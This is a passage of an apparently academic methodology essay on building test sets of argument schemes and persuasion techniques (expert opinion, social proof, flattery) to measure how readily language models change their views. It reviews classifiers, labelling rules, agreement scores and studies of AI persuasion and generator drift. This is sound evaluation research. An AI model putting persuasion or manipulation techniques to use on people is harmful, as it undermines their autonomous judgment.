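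The clearest evidence about NLAS-multi itself comes from a one-sentence test. In *An Argumentation Scheme-Based Framework for Automatic Reconstruction of Natural Language Enthymemes*, Delas, Plüss and Ruiz-Dolz (2024) used an enlarged version of the corpus with 3,888 English arguments. They trained a small version of BERT to name the scheme from a single premise alone, and it reached a macro F1 of 93 out of 100.

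A premise that calls someone an expert and names the subject almost certainly belongs to an argument from expert opinion. But the premise in the abortion "analogy" discussed earlier, that abortion deliberately ends a developing human being, shouldn't identify a scheme, because it could also support an argument from consequences, values or verbal classification. The classifier that was given only premises scored 93 over 20 schemes, which suggests that even premises of this kind often carry some mark of their template. A scheme is a way of getting from premises to a conclusion, so without conclusions this classifier can't have used the inference. The 99.3 for complete arguments is therefore weak evidence that the other classifier used it, though the arguments may still be good instances of their schemes.

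There is better evidence that classifiers can recognise schemes in new wording. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on CoCoLoFa and tested it on arguments generated by Gemini, so both the wording and the generator were new to it. Its label matched the requested scheme for 85.9% of the comparison arguments. Each of these arguments shared its topic with a known fallacy, so a classifier that relied on topic would often have chosen that fallacy's label, but this one did so only 0.4% of the time.

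Three prompted models, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B, showed the same pattern, choosing the argument's own scheme 70 to 86 percentage points more often than the fallacy's. Recognition across generators thus extends to models from 2026, although this test covered only eight fallacy types. The test also doesn't rule out cues that different writers share, such as the word "natural" in appeals to nature.

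Their classifier's output also depended little on whether an argument used its scheme correctly. It labelled 58.9% of Gemini's sound arguments fallacious when they shared a scheme with a fallacy, compared with 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's non-fallacious comments. This would be a serious defect in a tool that had to decide whether a model ought to change its view, but it isn't a defect in one that only has to name schemes.

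The same study also suggests how wording cues get into generated text. Touché 2026, a competition in fallacy detection, provides a set of sound Reddit arguments in several versions. The classifier labelled 24.6% of the original texts fallacious, and 26.2% after a rewrite that only made them understandable out of context. When the rewriter was given the fallacy and scheme associated with each argument, the figure rose to 36.6%. Singh and colleagues excluded that version from their main comparison as an artefact, but it is still informative because a generator prompted with a scheme's name and template is in the same position as that rewriter. The increase was in fallacy labels of any type, so it doesn't prove that the rewrites became more typical of their particular schemes.

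Researchers can get a clearer answer by varying the reasoning and the vocabulary independently. The earlier example of a physician who has run hospices for thirty years is an argument from expert opinion that never uses the word "expert". Its counterpart would use the word without the reasoning: "Experts in palliative care are expensive, so the hospital should train its nurses instead." A classifier that relies on vocabulary will get both wrong. A few dozen such pairs for each scheme, checked by blind readers, would reveal more than another high score on texts from the original templates.

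### Arguments built from logical templates

Labels are certain if a program builds the arguments from known schemes. In *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, Betz, Voigt and Richardson extended their eight basic deductive schemes to 71 by adding negations and compound predicates. They filled these schemes with statements about relatives, football fans and users of shampoo. In one argument, every workmate of Brad is a classmate of James and no classmate of James is a classmate of Theodore, so no workmate of Brad is a classmate of Theodore.

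The researchers controlled the scheme and the wording separately, so they could test each. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on some of the schemes and asked it to complete the last phrase of each conclusion. Before this training, it was right 21.4% of the time. The table gives its accuracy afterwards.

| Test arguments | Schemes in the training data | New schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence patterns and subjects as in training | 99.9% | 85.4% |
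| Reworded by hand | 99.2% | 82.0% |
| New sentence patterns and subjects | 89.0% | 69.4% |

Rewording the arguments made little difference to GPT-2's accuracy, so it hadn't simply memorised the sentence patterns. New patterns and subjects together reduced its accuracy more. Its results for new schemes are less impressive than they look, because many of these schemes are close variants of the ones it had learned. On a harder task, it also had to predict whether the conclusion contained a "not". With familiar patterns and subjects, it completed 60.3% of the new schemes' conclusions correctly and gave the exact opposite in 16.9% of cases. Before training, it had given the opposite only 1.5% of the time, so it had learned the form of a conclusion more reliably than which conclusion follows.

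Training on the template-built corpus improved GPT-2's accuracy on sentence pairs in which one sentence may entail or contradict the other. It didn't help with less artificial arguments, either in choosing the missing premise of an informal argument or in answering questions from a Chinese civil service exam. Everyday moral arguments require restoring a missing premise, and the corpus contained no examples of this because every premise was already included.

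These results are now mainly of historical interest, because current models are vastly larger than GPT-2 and its failures are a poor guide to theirs. Model size already mattered a great deal in 2020. After the same training, the largest version of GPT-2 that was tested completed an argument about whether Hermes is a philosopher correctly in all 100 attempts, and the smallest did so in two. However, the labels in a corpus of this kind are still just as certain, and its language is just as artificial.

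### Certain labels or natural text

The features that make a label certain also make it easy to guess from the wording. A program that builds an argument from a template guarantees the scheme by stating every part of it, but this makes the wording stiff. The language in NLAS-multi is more varied, but its labels are somewhat less certain and need human checking. On *Question Time*, the language is entirely natural, but about half the arguments received no scheme label, and two experts often disagreed about the rest. Text from a generator that writes free prose about euthanasia falls somewhere between NLAS-multi and *Question Time*.

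This matters for the model under test as well as for the classifier. The earlier argument was that euthanasia is wrong because palliative-care physicians oppose it. Its complete form states the doubtful premise that these physicians are experts on the question, so a model can reject that premise directly. The everyday form leaves the premise unstated, so the model has to identify it first. Pastor and Oostdijk regard identifying the pattern of inference as central to restoring what an enthymeme leaves out. A model that recognises appeals to expertise only by their usual phrases would have trouble with that step.

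Such a model might therefore reject the textbook version and accept the everyday one. The opposite could also happen, because a complete argument may look more rigorous and persuade a model that would have ignored a passing remark about physicians. Results for one version shouldn't be assumed to hold for the other without a test, so a robustness score from textbook forms alone shouldn't be reported as robustness to the scheme in general.

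A practical compromise is to write each argument in two versions. The researcher first generates the complete form and checks its label, then has the generator rewrite it as ordinary prose with one premise left out. Blind readers label the prose version, since the rewrite may have changed the scheme. They should also be able to restore the missing premise. Mechanical deletion of the kind used on NLAS-multi doesn't ensure that they can. It reduced some texts to a conclusion alone, such as "euthanasia can be morally justifiable", which keeps its label but has no identifiable scheme. With both versions, the researcher can compare the model's responses and see how much its robustness depends on having the premises spelled out.

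## How should an argument that combines several schemes be labelled?

When a generator turns a textbook argument into ordinary prose, it may leave out a premise, but it may also bring in a second scheme. A label that names one scheme then describes only part of the text. How much this matters depends on how the schemes fit together, and there are at least four possibilities:

| Arrangement | Example | Schemes |
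|---|---|---|
| Nested | Dr Lee, a professor of palliative medicine, says parliament should reject euthanasia because it would frighten disabled patients. So parliament should reject it. | The writer argues from expert opinion. The argument from consequences is Dr Lee's, and the writer reports it. |
| Chained | Dr Lee says that legal euthanasia would frighten disabled patients, so it would. Parliament should therefore reject it. | Expert opinion supports the claim about harm, which then supports the advice. |
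| Side by side | Legal euthanasia would frighten disabled patients. Dr Lee also advises against it. So parliament should reject it. | Consequences and expert opinion each support the advice. |
| Overlapping | Legal euthanasia would give dying patients control over their last days, and such control is precious, so parliament should legalise it. | A single inference fits both consequences and values. |

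Argumentation theorists call a chain a "serial" structure and independent reasons a "convergent" one (Yu and Zenker, 2022, *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*). In a "linked" structure, the premises support the conclusion only together, like the two premises of an argument from expert opinion. A linked argument can therefore have several premises and still use only one scheme.

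Schemes can also overlap because one is a special case of another. A slippery slope argument always warns of bad consequences, but Walton and Macagno point out that it also needs a premise that the process, once started, will repeat itself until nobody can control it. Labelling it "negative consequences" is therefore accurate but leaves out what makes it a slippery slope.

### Where expert opinion ends in an argument about cannabis

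Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues reprint a chained argument labelled "expert opinion" from NLAS-multi. Its major premise is that Dr Nora Volkow is an expert in neuroscience and drug abuse research, and its minor premise is that she says legalising cannabis can harm public health, for example through addiction and cognitive impairment. It concludes that legalisation "is not advisable as it can have negative public health outcomes".

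In the template for expert opinion, an expert asserts A, and the conclusion is that A is true. Here A is the claim about public health, which appears in the conclusion only after the word "as". The advice against legalisation is a further claim, and the text doesn't attribute it to Volkow. Written out in full, the argument has two steps:

1. Volkow is an expert on drug abuse, and she says that legalising cannabis can harm public health.
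2. Therefore, legalising cannabis can harm public health (expert opinion).
3. Therefore, legalising cannabis is not advisable (consequences).

Each step is open to different objections. Someone who doubts the expert opinion will ask whether Volkow said this and whether other experts agree. Someone who doubts the argument from consequences may accept everything she said and reply that legalisation would also keep people out of prison. If a model isn't persuaded by this text, we can't tell from its verdict alone which step failed to persuade it. The judges that confused expert opinion with consequences on EthiX may sometimes have been picking up a second inference that was really in the text.

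The generator could have avoided the second step in two ways. It could have stopped at the claim about public health, but the request required the argument to take a side on legalisation. Or it could have had Volkow say that legalisation is inadvisable. That would be a pure argument from expert opinion, but a weaker one, since legalisation also raises questions about policing and personal liberty that a neuroscientist has no special authority to settle.

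Requests for arguments from expert opinion on moral questions will often raise this choice, because experts usually have the most authority on facts, and getting from a fact to advice takes another inference.

### Why moral arguments combine schemes

Macagno and colleagues' fever example showed that one causal relation can support several inferences. The name "cause to effect" describes both a relation between two things in the world and a direction of reasoning. Other schemes are named after only one of these, or after something else, such as the source of a claim. Since the names describe different aspects of an argument, several can apply to it at once.

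Macagno and Walton similarly model a practical argument (an argument that someone should do something) as a cluster of three types of inference, rather than a single step from a goal and a means to an action. Classificatory inferences concern what kind of thing an action or situation is, evaluative ones concern whether it is good or bad, and practical ones concern what to do about it.

One argument for euthanasia is that a lethal injection at a patient's request is a way of relieving suffering, that relieving suffering is good, and that doctors should therefore be free to give the injection. An opponent may agree that relieving suffering is good but classify the injection as killing. Macagno and Walton stress that people can disagree deeply about how to classify something as well as how to rank values. A reader who has to give this argument a single label must decide which of its three steps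 to ignore.

Arguments from values, arguments from consequences and practical reasoning are especially hard to separate. In the earlier example, legal euthanasia might spare dying patients weeks of pain, so parliament should legalise it. This is an argument from consequences because the advice rests on an outcome. But the outcome is good only if relief from pain is valuable, which is the kind of premise an argument from values needs. Someone could also restate the argument as practical reasoning, with less suffering as the goal and legalisation as the means. The label mostly depends on whether the writer mentions the outcome, the value or the goal, so a paraphrase can change the label without changing the reasoning much.

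The three aren't always interchangeable. "Euthanasia disrespects human life, so doctors should refuse to perform it" appeals to a value without predicting any effect. Readers can ask whether an argument would still work if the action had no further effects. Consequences is the wrong label if it would, but an argument that depends on those effects may still belong under both consequences and values.

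### Deleting one component

ICAR's *Linked Argumentation* gives a deletion test for finding independent reasons. If what remains is still an argument when one statement is assumed to be false or missing, the structure is convergent. In the side-by-side example from the table, Dr Lee's advice and the claim about disabled patients each still support the conclusion without the other.

If the reader deletes Volkow from the cannabis argument, the text still argues that legalisation is inadvisable because it can harm public health. If the reader instead deletes the claim about harm, both from her statement and from the conclusion, the text only says that Volkow is an expert and that legalisation is inadvisable. Deleting only the expert would wrongly suggest that the argument has two independent reasons, so readers should delete each component in turn. An argument with independent reasons still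 supports its conclusion after either deletion, whereas a chain like this one does so only when the earlier link is deleted.

The test has several versions, which can give different results. In *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, Yu (2025) lists five that Walton collected. Four come from two choices: whether to treat the deleted premise as false or merely unproven, and whether the remaining support has to vanish or only become insufficient. The fifth is whether the premises support the conclusion much more strongly together than separately. Suppose Dr Lee's advice and the fears of disabled patients each give parliament some reason to reject euthanasia, but neither is enough alone. Deleting one leaves some support but not enough, so the two count as linked if the support only has to become insufficient, but as independent if it has to vanish.

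The test can also misclassify bad arguments. Yu gives the example that an air conditioner is better than a fan because it is cheaper and easier to install. These are clearly two separate reasons, but both are false. If a reader deletes either one, the other gives no real support, so the test wrongly classifies them as linked. A robustness study needs bad arguments, so readers should suppose that the remaining premises are true and ask whether they *would* support the conclusion.

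Yu and Zenker make the more basic objection that the test requires readers to judge how well premises support a conclusion before they have worked out the argument's structure. This is a serious problem for a definition of structure, but it matters less for labelling, where readers only have to decide whether an inference is present, not how strong it is. Some cases still have no clear answer. In an example Yu takes from the philosopher James Freeman, the argument is that a man has been swimming because his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down. The wet suit and the hair could be two separate signs or one combined piece of evidence.

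The deletion test also can't resolve overlap, because an inference that fits two definitions has no second part to remove. It works poorly on enthymemes too, since a reader may restore whatever the researcher deletes. Yu proposes identifying an argument's structure by counting the schemes it can instantiate. This may suit a theorist who already knows which schemes those are, but it can't help a labeller who is still trying to find them.

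### Four labelling rules

The simplest rule is to give each text the single label that fits best. This makes match rates easy to calculate and works well for arguments with one inference and one plausible label, but it leaves one of the two steps in the cannabis argument unlabelled.

A second option is to label the argument with a main scheme and secondary ones. Readers then need a definition of "main". If "main" means the most prominent scheme, the cannabis argument is mainly from expert opinion, because both its stated premises concern Volkow. If it means the scheme that leads to the final conclusion, the argument is mainly from consequences. Unless they are told which definition to use, two careful readers could disagree on every argument of this type.

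Readers can also mark all the schemes present. In *R-Debater*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this rule for a system that writes debate speeches with the help of earlier ones. They gave a language model one speech at a time from Chinese debating tournaments, with a list of seven schemes, and told it to mark every scheme that appeared. The model had to justify each label in at most 40 words that referred to the speech, and to return an empty answer if it found no scheme.

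This rule suits nested, chained and side-by-side arguments, but it can add an extra scheme when a single inference fits two. The claim that, without regulation, new technology will cause privacy violations and harm society is given in the prompt as an example of causal argumentation, but a reader could also take it as a warning about negative consequences. If the model marks both, a researcher can't tell from the labels whether the speech contains two inferences or one inference with two labels.

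Under the last rule, the researcher accepts any label from a set of alternatives. Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) developed this rule for *MAFALDA*, a benchmark that tests whether people and models can find and name fallacies. They combined four existing datasets into 9,745 texts, discarded the old labels, and relabelled 200 randomly chosen texts themselves. They discussed each fallacious passage and either agreed on one label or allowed several. For each label, they also had to fill in the fallacy's template with content from the passage, which made it harder to accept a label on a vague impression.

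Helwe and colleagues accept either of two labels for one of their examples, the argument that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. It is false causality if the two results are unrelated. It is causal oversimplification if the earlier win helps him but other factors matter too.

They can also record two separate fallacies in the same passage by listing the passage twice, and a reader then has to find both. If "no fallacy" is among the alternatives, a reader who leaves the passage unlabelled is not penalised. The same notation works for schemes. The chained example about Dr Lee would have two entries, one for expert opinion and one for consequences, and the overlapping example would have a single entry that accepts either consequences or values.

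Helwe and colleagues report that 65 of 203 passages (32%) had at least two acceptable labels, although they give the share as 28% and elsewhere count 268 passages. Labelling the 200 texts took 130 person-hours, or 39 minutes per text.

Four other people then labelled 20 of the texts. Their average F1 for naming the specific fallacy was 0.186 against MAFALDA's labels, and between 0.093 and 0.144 when each person's labels were the reference for the others. Helwe and colleagues treat this as evidence that their labels are better, but a reference that accepts several answers is also easier to match. MAFALDA's labels also gave the highest score when the question was only whether a passage was fallacious (0.749 against at most 0.696), where alternative names make no difference. This is somewhat better evidence, although the optional passages may still have raised the score, and 20 texts is a small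 sample.

All these scores are low partly because people had to find the passages as well as choose among more than 20 fallacies. The best of the 13 models tested, GPT-3.5, scored 0.138 on the full 200 texts. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the benchmark's design is more useful today than its ranking.

### Scoring agreement on sets of labels

If readers mark all the schemes present, two of them can agree in part. Jaccard overlap measures this by dividing the number of labels that both readers gave by the number that at least one of them gave:

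J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here are made-up labels from two readers for four texts:

| Text | Reader A | Reader B | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | expert opinion, consequences | consequences | 1/2 |
| 2 | analogy | analogy | 1 |
| 3 | values, consequences | values, practical reasoning | 1/3 |
| 4 | example | analogy | 0 |

The average overlap is about 0.46, although the readers gave identical sets for only one text in four. The formula gives 0/0 for texts where neither reader marks anything, so these need a separate rule. Most researchers would count them as full agreement.

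Li and colleagues report an average Jaccard overlap of 0.737 between their model and human experts. Unlike kappa, Jaccard overlap isn't corrected for chance. Two readers who each marked three of seven schemes at random would overlap by about 0.30 on average, so 0.737 is good but less impressive than the same score would be on a scale where chance is zero. The kappa for the separate yes-or-no decisions was 0.72.

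Li and colleagues also report a Hamming loss of 0.129, which is the share of yes-or-no decisions on which the model and the experts differ. The model makes seven decisions per speech, one for each scheme, so it differs from the experts on about 0.9 schemes per speech on average, although Li and colleagues say the loss means errors are rare.

For a held-out test, the most important figure is recall. Li and colleagues don't report it, but it can be estimated from the overlap J and the model's precision P, which was 0.823. If the averages behave like pooled counts, recall R satisfies

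1/R = 1 + 1/J − 1/P

which makes R about 0.88. The model would therefore miss about one scheme in eight. Together with the Hamming loss, the same figures imply that the experts marked nearly three schemes per speech. This estimate is rough, but it predicts a kappa of 0.74, close to the published 0.72. The speeches are 1,000 to 1,500 Chinese characters long, so a short generated argument will usually contain fewer schemes.

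Jaccard overlap is the wrong score for alternative labels. If one reader accepts "values or consequences" and another accepts only "values", their overlap is only one half, even though they don't disagree about how many inferences the text contains. It is better to check whether each reader's preferred label is among those the other accepts. Researchers who record both alternatives and combinations should keep them separate in the data, because a plain list of labels could mean "and" or "or".

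### Choosing a rule for a held-out test

Suppose a model was trained on arguments from consequences, and expert opinion is the held-out family. Under the single-label rule, the cannabis argument goes into the test set as expert opinion. But the model can respond to the familiar second step and ignore Volkow, so its answer is little evidence of how it handles an unfamiliar scheme.

Readers screening a test set should mark every scheme in each text and list the acceptable alternatives for each inference. A text belongs in the strict test set only if none of these labels is a trained scheme. The labels should cover schemes inside reported arguments, because Dr Lee's reasoning about disabled patients can affect a model's response even if the writer cites only her authority. The same readers should also check the training texts for the held-out scheme.

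The match rate needs a different rule because it measures how often the generator did what the researcher asked. She might count an argument as a match if the requested scheme appears anywhere in it, or only if that scheme leads to the final conclusion. The cannabis argument meets the first standard but not the second.

Strict screening can remove most of the candidate texts. If each of six trained schemes appears in 20% of them, independently of the others, only 0.8⁶, or about 26%, contain none of the six. The real share could be higher or lower, because schemes tend to occur together. If Macagno and Walton are right about practical arguments, a researcher who trains on values or consequences will struggle to find any realistic moral advice that passes.

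The remaining texts are likely to be short and to argue for a claim of fact or principle, whereas people trying to change someone's mind about euthanasia usually give several reasons and say what should happen. A model could do well on these texts and still be persuaded by an argument that combines an unfamiliar appeal to expertise with a familiar warning about consequences.

Splitting independent reasons into separate texts can save some of the lost material. *The Linked Convergent Distinction* (2014) recommends evaluating each argument for a conclusion as if there were no others. But there is some dispute about how to combine the results. The philosopher John Pollock, whom the same paper discusses, doubted that independent reasons add up, and took a case to be as strong as its strongest argument. A researcher who tests the reasons together therefore has to decide how much a model's view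 *should* change when it is given two of them.

Chained arguments are harder to split, so it makes sense to keep them in a second test set and report the results separately. The researcher can then use the deletion test as an experiment, showing the model the cannabis argument with and without the appeal to Volkow, which is replaced with neutral text of similar length so that length doesn't explain any difference. If the model changes its view equally often in both versions, the appeal to expertise probably had little effect. If it changes its view more often when the appeal is included, the difference estimates what the held-out scheme adds to an argument the model can already handle.

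## Do generated arguments drift toward the same general rhetoric?

In the cannabis argument, a second scheme came in because the request needed one. Generic drift, in which a generator falls back on its usual appeals whatever the request, belongs with a group of four faults, each of which needs its own check. Suppose a researcher asks for social proof in favour of a bill to legalise euthanasia. These made-up texts show what can go wrong:

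| Fault | Text | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The technique is missing | "The bill would spare dying patients weeks of pain, so parliament should pass it." | The text doesn't mention that anyone agrees. |
| The technique carries little of the argument | "Many people support the bill. It would spare dying patients weeks of pain, let them die at home and protect the doctors who help them, so parliament should pass it." | Without its first sentence, the argument is almost the same. |
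| Families become alike | Social proof: "Most nurses back the bill, because nobody should suffer needlessly and safeguards prevent abuse." Storytelling: "After my father's last month I back the bill, because nobody should suffer needlessly and safeguards prevent abuse." | Both techniques are present, but the two texts give the same reasons. |
| Other features change with the technique | Social proof: "Four in five voters, nine in ten nurses and a majority in every region back the bill. The question is settled." Flattery: "You are a thoughtful person, so you may come to support the bill." | The social-proof text is more confident and contains figures. |

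A text that lacks its labelled technique lowers the match rate. Texts with the other faults can still pass verification because they contain the technique, so a high match rate doesn't rule out drift.

### What models do when nobody asks them to persuade

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (April 2026) audited which appeals GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 use by default. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, which covered politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. A language model wrote the user's side of the conversation in one of 15 styles, such as arguing or venting.

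Combining 40 questions, 15 styles, five models and two sets of instructions produced 6,000 conversations. In half of them, the answering model was told only to write the next reply, and in the other half it was told to convince the user that its answer was correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each reply with up to three techniques from a list of 40 persuasion techniques. For comparison, it also labelled the most upvoted human comments on the same Reddit posts.

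| | Model replies, no request to persuade | Human comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number labelled | 7,657 | 372 |
| At least one technique | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 34.3% | 4.9% |
| Techniques that appeared at all | 35 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

To validate the labels, two experts labelled 53 model replies and 65 Reddit comments. For the model replies, kappa was 0.847 when the researchers pooled all the decisions but 0.597 when every technique counted equally, so the experts agreed less about the rarer techniques. For the comments, both figures were above 0.9. The experts seem to have discussed their disagreements before the researchers calculated kappa. If so, these figures overstate how much the experts agreed independently.

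The researchers compared Gemini's labels with the experts', counting a label as correct if either expert had marked that technique. If their two scores are defined in the usual way, Gemini gave at least one correct label to 98.1% of the model replies, but only 58.3% of its labels were correct. For the comments, the figures were 73.3% and 60.8%. The percentages for single techniques are therefore rough. If two in five of the "logical appeal" labels on model replies were wrong and all of those on comments were right, the rates of logical appeal would be 41% for model replies and 23% for comments. Errors of that size would narrow the gap but not close it, although Gemini may also have missed some logical appeals in the comments.

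A broad definition of logical appeal explains part of the gap. Gemini's instructions include an explanation of how nicotine patches ease withdrawal as an example of one, and by that standard it's hard to answer a factual question without making a logical appeal. The rate of logical appeals was highest in the forum for simple explanations, at 82.0%. Models' defaults also vary by subject. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. The user's style made much less difference than the subject.

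These findings on unprompted behaviour suggest that a generator will drift towards reasoning and framing, but they don't show that explicit requests for flattery or social proof fail. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to persuade, logical appeals rose to 77.4% and framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, while invitations to the user to reflect fell to 3.7%. The instructions named no technique, but they did ask for clarity and coherence, which may encourage logical appeals.

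The 77.4% shows a weakness of match rates, because a researcher who asked these models for logical appeals might measure a match rate of about 77% even if her request had no effect.

### Experiments that assign a strategy

Direct evidence has to come from experiments that tell a model which strategy to use and then check the text. The largest is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, who had 19 models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 adults in the UK. They randomly assigned the models one of eight prompts. Five asked for a particular strategy:

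- information, which means giving many facts and much evidence
- storytelling
- norms, which means showing that other people agree
- moral reframing, which means fitting the case to the listener's values
- deep canvassing, which means drawing out the listener's views before arguing

The other prompts asked for a mixture of devices from parliamentary debates, let the model choose among all the strategies, or just told it to be as persuasive as possible.

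The researchers did in effect check that the information prompt produced the intended strategy. GPT-4o counted the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and the count was consistently highest under this prompt. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, for example, made over 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. On 198 messages, the automatic counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

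The main text reports no similar count of stories, norms or moral appeals, so the direct evidence that models follow an assigned strategy is strongest for the strategy that is easiest to count. Moral reframing and deep canvassing persuaded people less than the plain prompt did, but without such a count we can't tell whether these strategies are weak or the models used them poorly.

In the same experiment, other features changed along with the strategy. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, the number of claims correlated with persuasiveness at 0.76, though the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. If storytelling and norms differ in persuasiveness, some of the difference may therefore come from how many claims each prompt produced.

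The effect of a prompt can also depend on the model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an information prompt made Claude models more persuasive and GPT models less persuasive. To find out why, the researchers used a language model to assess how important each strategy was within a conversation. This is a useful addition to checking whether a strategy is present, because it can catch a technique that appears in one sentence but adds nothing to the argument. GPT-5 mini then generated explanations for the differences, which are best treated as hypotheses.

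### Do varied prompts produce varied reasons?

A generator can follow every request for a technique and still give the same few reasons each time. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 essays that people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five models on the same questions. It found that 65.3% of the people's main arguments had no close counterpart in the same debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. This probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the study reduced each model's essays on a question to one representative argument, which hides any variation among those essays.

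One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping essential hygiene but giving up the pursuit of sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this, and another wrote about religious purification.

When each model was asked to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini). But a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct main arguments that people had made, and many of the arguments it added were ones no human writer had used.

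In a third condition, the closest to assigning a technique, the researchers gave the model a human writer's main argument, a short biography and a tone to imitate. They then looked at 16 debates in which people and models defended the same main argument. When one model wrote on behalf of different people, 18.4% of its supporting reasons were unique, compared with 41.0% of the people's own. The reasons evidently varied much less between a model's assigned voices than between human writers.

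Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, tested newer models in July 2026. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debated 71 motions in six languages. To measure repetition, Lai compared each argument with the earlier arguments in the same debate and recorded its cosine similarity to the closest one. Cosine similarity was calculated from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. It is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

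An extra instruction told the models to add at least one new argument, example, mechanism, affected group or trade-off per turn. It lowered the average similarity in all six languages under all three embedding models, but never by more than 0.027.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the models added few new arguments, because the score measures repetition poorly. On 200 pairs that people had labelled, its rank correlation with their labels was only 0.195. Some high-scoring pairs contained a rebuttal, which resembles the claim it attacks. The score also depends on the language. Debates in Chinese scored 0.047 higher than debates in English, but the gap shrank to 0.009 when Lai translated the Chinese debates into English and scored them again.

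*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows why similarity scores need a suitable baseline. Part of Jiang and colleagues' evidence that models converge on the same answers was that answers to one prompt were far more similar than answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. But Schaeffer and colleagues found a median of 0.70 to 0.72 for answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. Much of the apparent sameness therefore came from answering the same prompt. Some of it remained, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

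They also tried five new wordings of the request for a metaphor, on 12 topics and 15 models. Telling a model it was a poet who avoids clichés raised one measure of how widely the embeddings spread from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, which gives little weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The idea count is also uncertain because the model that labelled the ideas couldn't classify 39% to 45% of the answers to the strongest rewordings, up from 20%.

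These studies suggest that new instructions change wording more reliably than they change reasons. None of them tested prompts that request particular schemes, and metaphors are very different from moral arguments, so the size of the effect may differ for arguments generated to use a particular scheme.

A researcher may deliberately give every family the same reasons so that differences in content don't affect her comparison of the techniques. Shared reasons become a problem when she hasn't planned them and the technique adds little, because the families then differ mainly in name.

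### Measuring drift

A useful starting point is the rate of unrequested techniques. To measure it, the reader or judge marks every technique present, as GPT-5.1 did with logical argument, emotion and credibility for *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026). The researcher can then calculate how much difference a request for technique t makes:

effect of request = (share with t when she requests t) − (share with t when she requests something else)

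Suppose a generator cites evidence in 85% of the texts where it was asked for evidence, and in 80% of the texts where it was asked for flattery. Asking for evidence raised the rate by only five percentage points over asking for flattery, even though the 85% match rate looks good. It also helps to generate a batch with no assigned technique, to see what the generator does by default.

Rare techniques can inflate raw agreement, just as rare failures can. In an October 2026 check for *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), people reviewed a judge's verdicts on 11 manipulative strategies in 30 conversations and agreed with 95% of them. For the six most common strategies, agreement was 91%. These figures imply nearly perfect agreement on the other five, probably because those strategies rarely appeared. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately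 for each technique. The reviewers saw the judge's verdicts, so they were verifying its labels rather than labelling the conversations independently.

A family-by-family confusion matrix shows where the failures go. Each row is a requested technique, and each column is the main technique that blind readers chose. Here are made-up results for 100 texts per family:

| Requested | Social proof | Flattery | Storytelling | Logical appeal | None of these |
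|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | 62 | 2 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Flattery | 4 | 55 | 4 | 34 | 3 |
| Storytelling | 2 | 1 | 70 | 25 | 2 |
| Logical appeal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 95 | 3 |

In the matrix, readers labelled 89 of the 118 mismatched texts as logical appeals. This pattern indicates generic drift, in which requests for different techniques fail in the same direction. If two families only overlapped, readers would mistake each for the other, as they often do with analogy and example. The average match rate of 70.5% can't distinguish drift from overlap. Readers recognized 95% of the requested logical appeals, but nearly half of all the texts they labelled as logical appeals came from other requests.

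To find out whether families have become alike, the researcher can check whether two texts from the same family are more similar, on average, than two texts from different families. All the texts should argue the same side of the same claim, since two arguments for euthanasia will resemble each other whatever their technique. She can then shuffle the family labels many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. Stock phrases from a template could also produce a difference, even if the families reason alike, so readers should look at a sample of pairs and say whether the two texts give the same reason.

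When a feature changes along with a technique, the researcher needs matched comparisons. She pairs texts from two families that argue the same side of the same claim, and compares their length, number of checkable facts, confidence of wording and reasons. If social-proof texts have twice as many facts as flattery texts, she can select pairs with similar numbers of facts and see whether the tested model still responds differently to the two families.

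Some differences between texts are part of the technique, and matching shouldn't remove them. An information strategy has to include extra facts, and social proof has to mention what other people think. The researcher should decide which features define each technique before she looks at the texts. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), GPT-4o wrote messages using four types of appeal and then paraphrased them, adding statistics in one version. Varying the appeal and the statistics separately lets researchers study the effect of each, but someone has to check that an emotional appeal is still mainly emotional after the statistics are added.

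### Countermeasures and their side effects

Scheme templates make it harder for a generator to leave out the requested reasoning, but they also give each family a recognisable vocabulary. Techniques such as flattery have no premises to put in a template, but the prompt can specify what the key passage must do, for example praise the reader's judgment and present support for the bill as a sign of it. The generator is then less likely to confine the technique to a passing remark.

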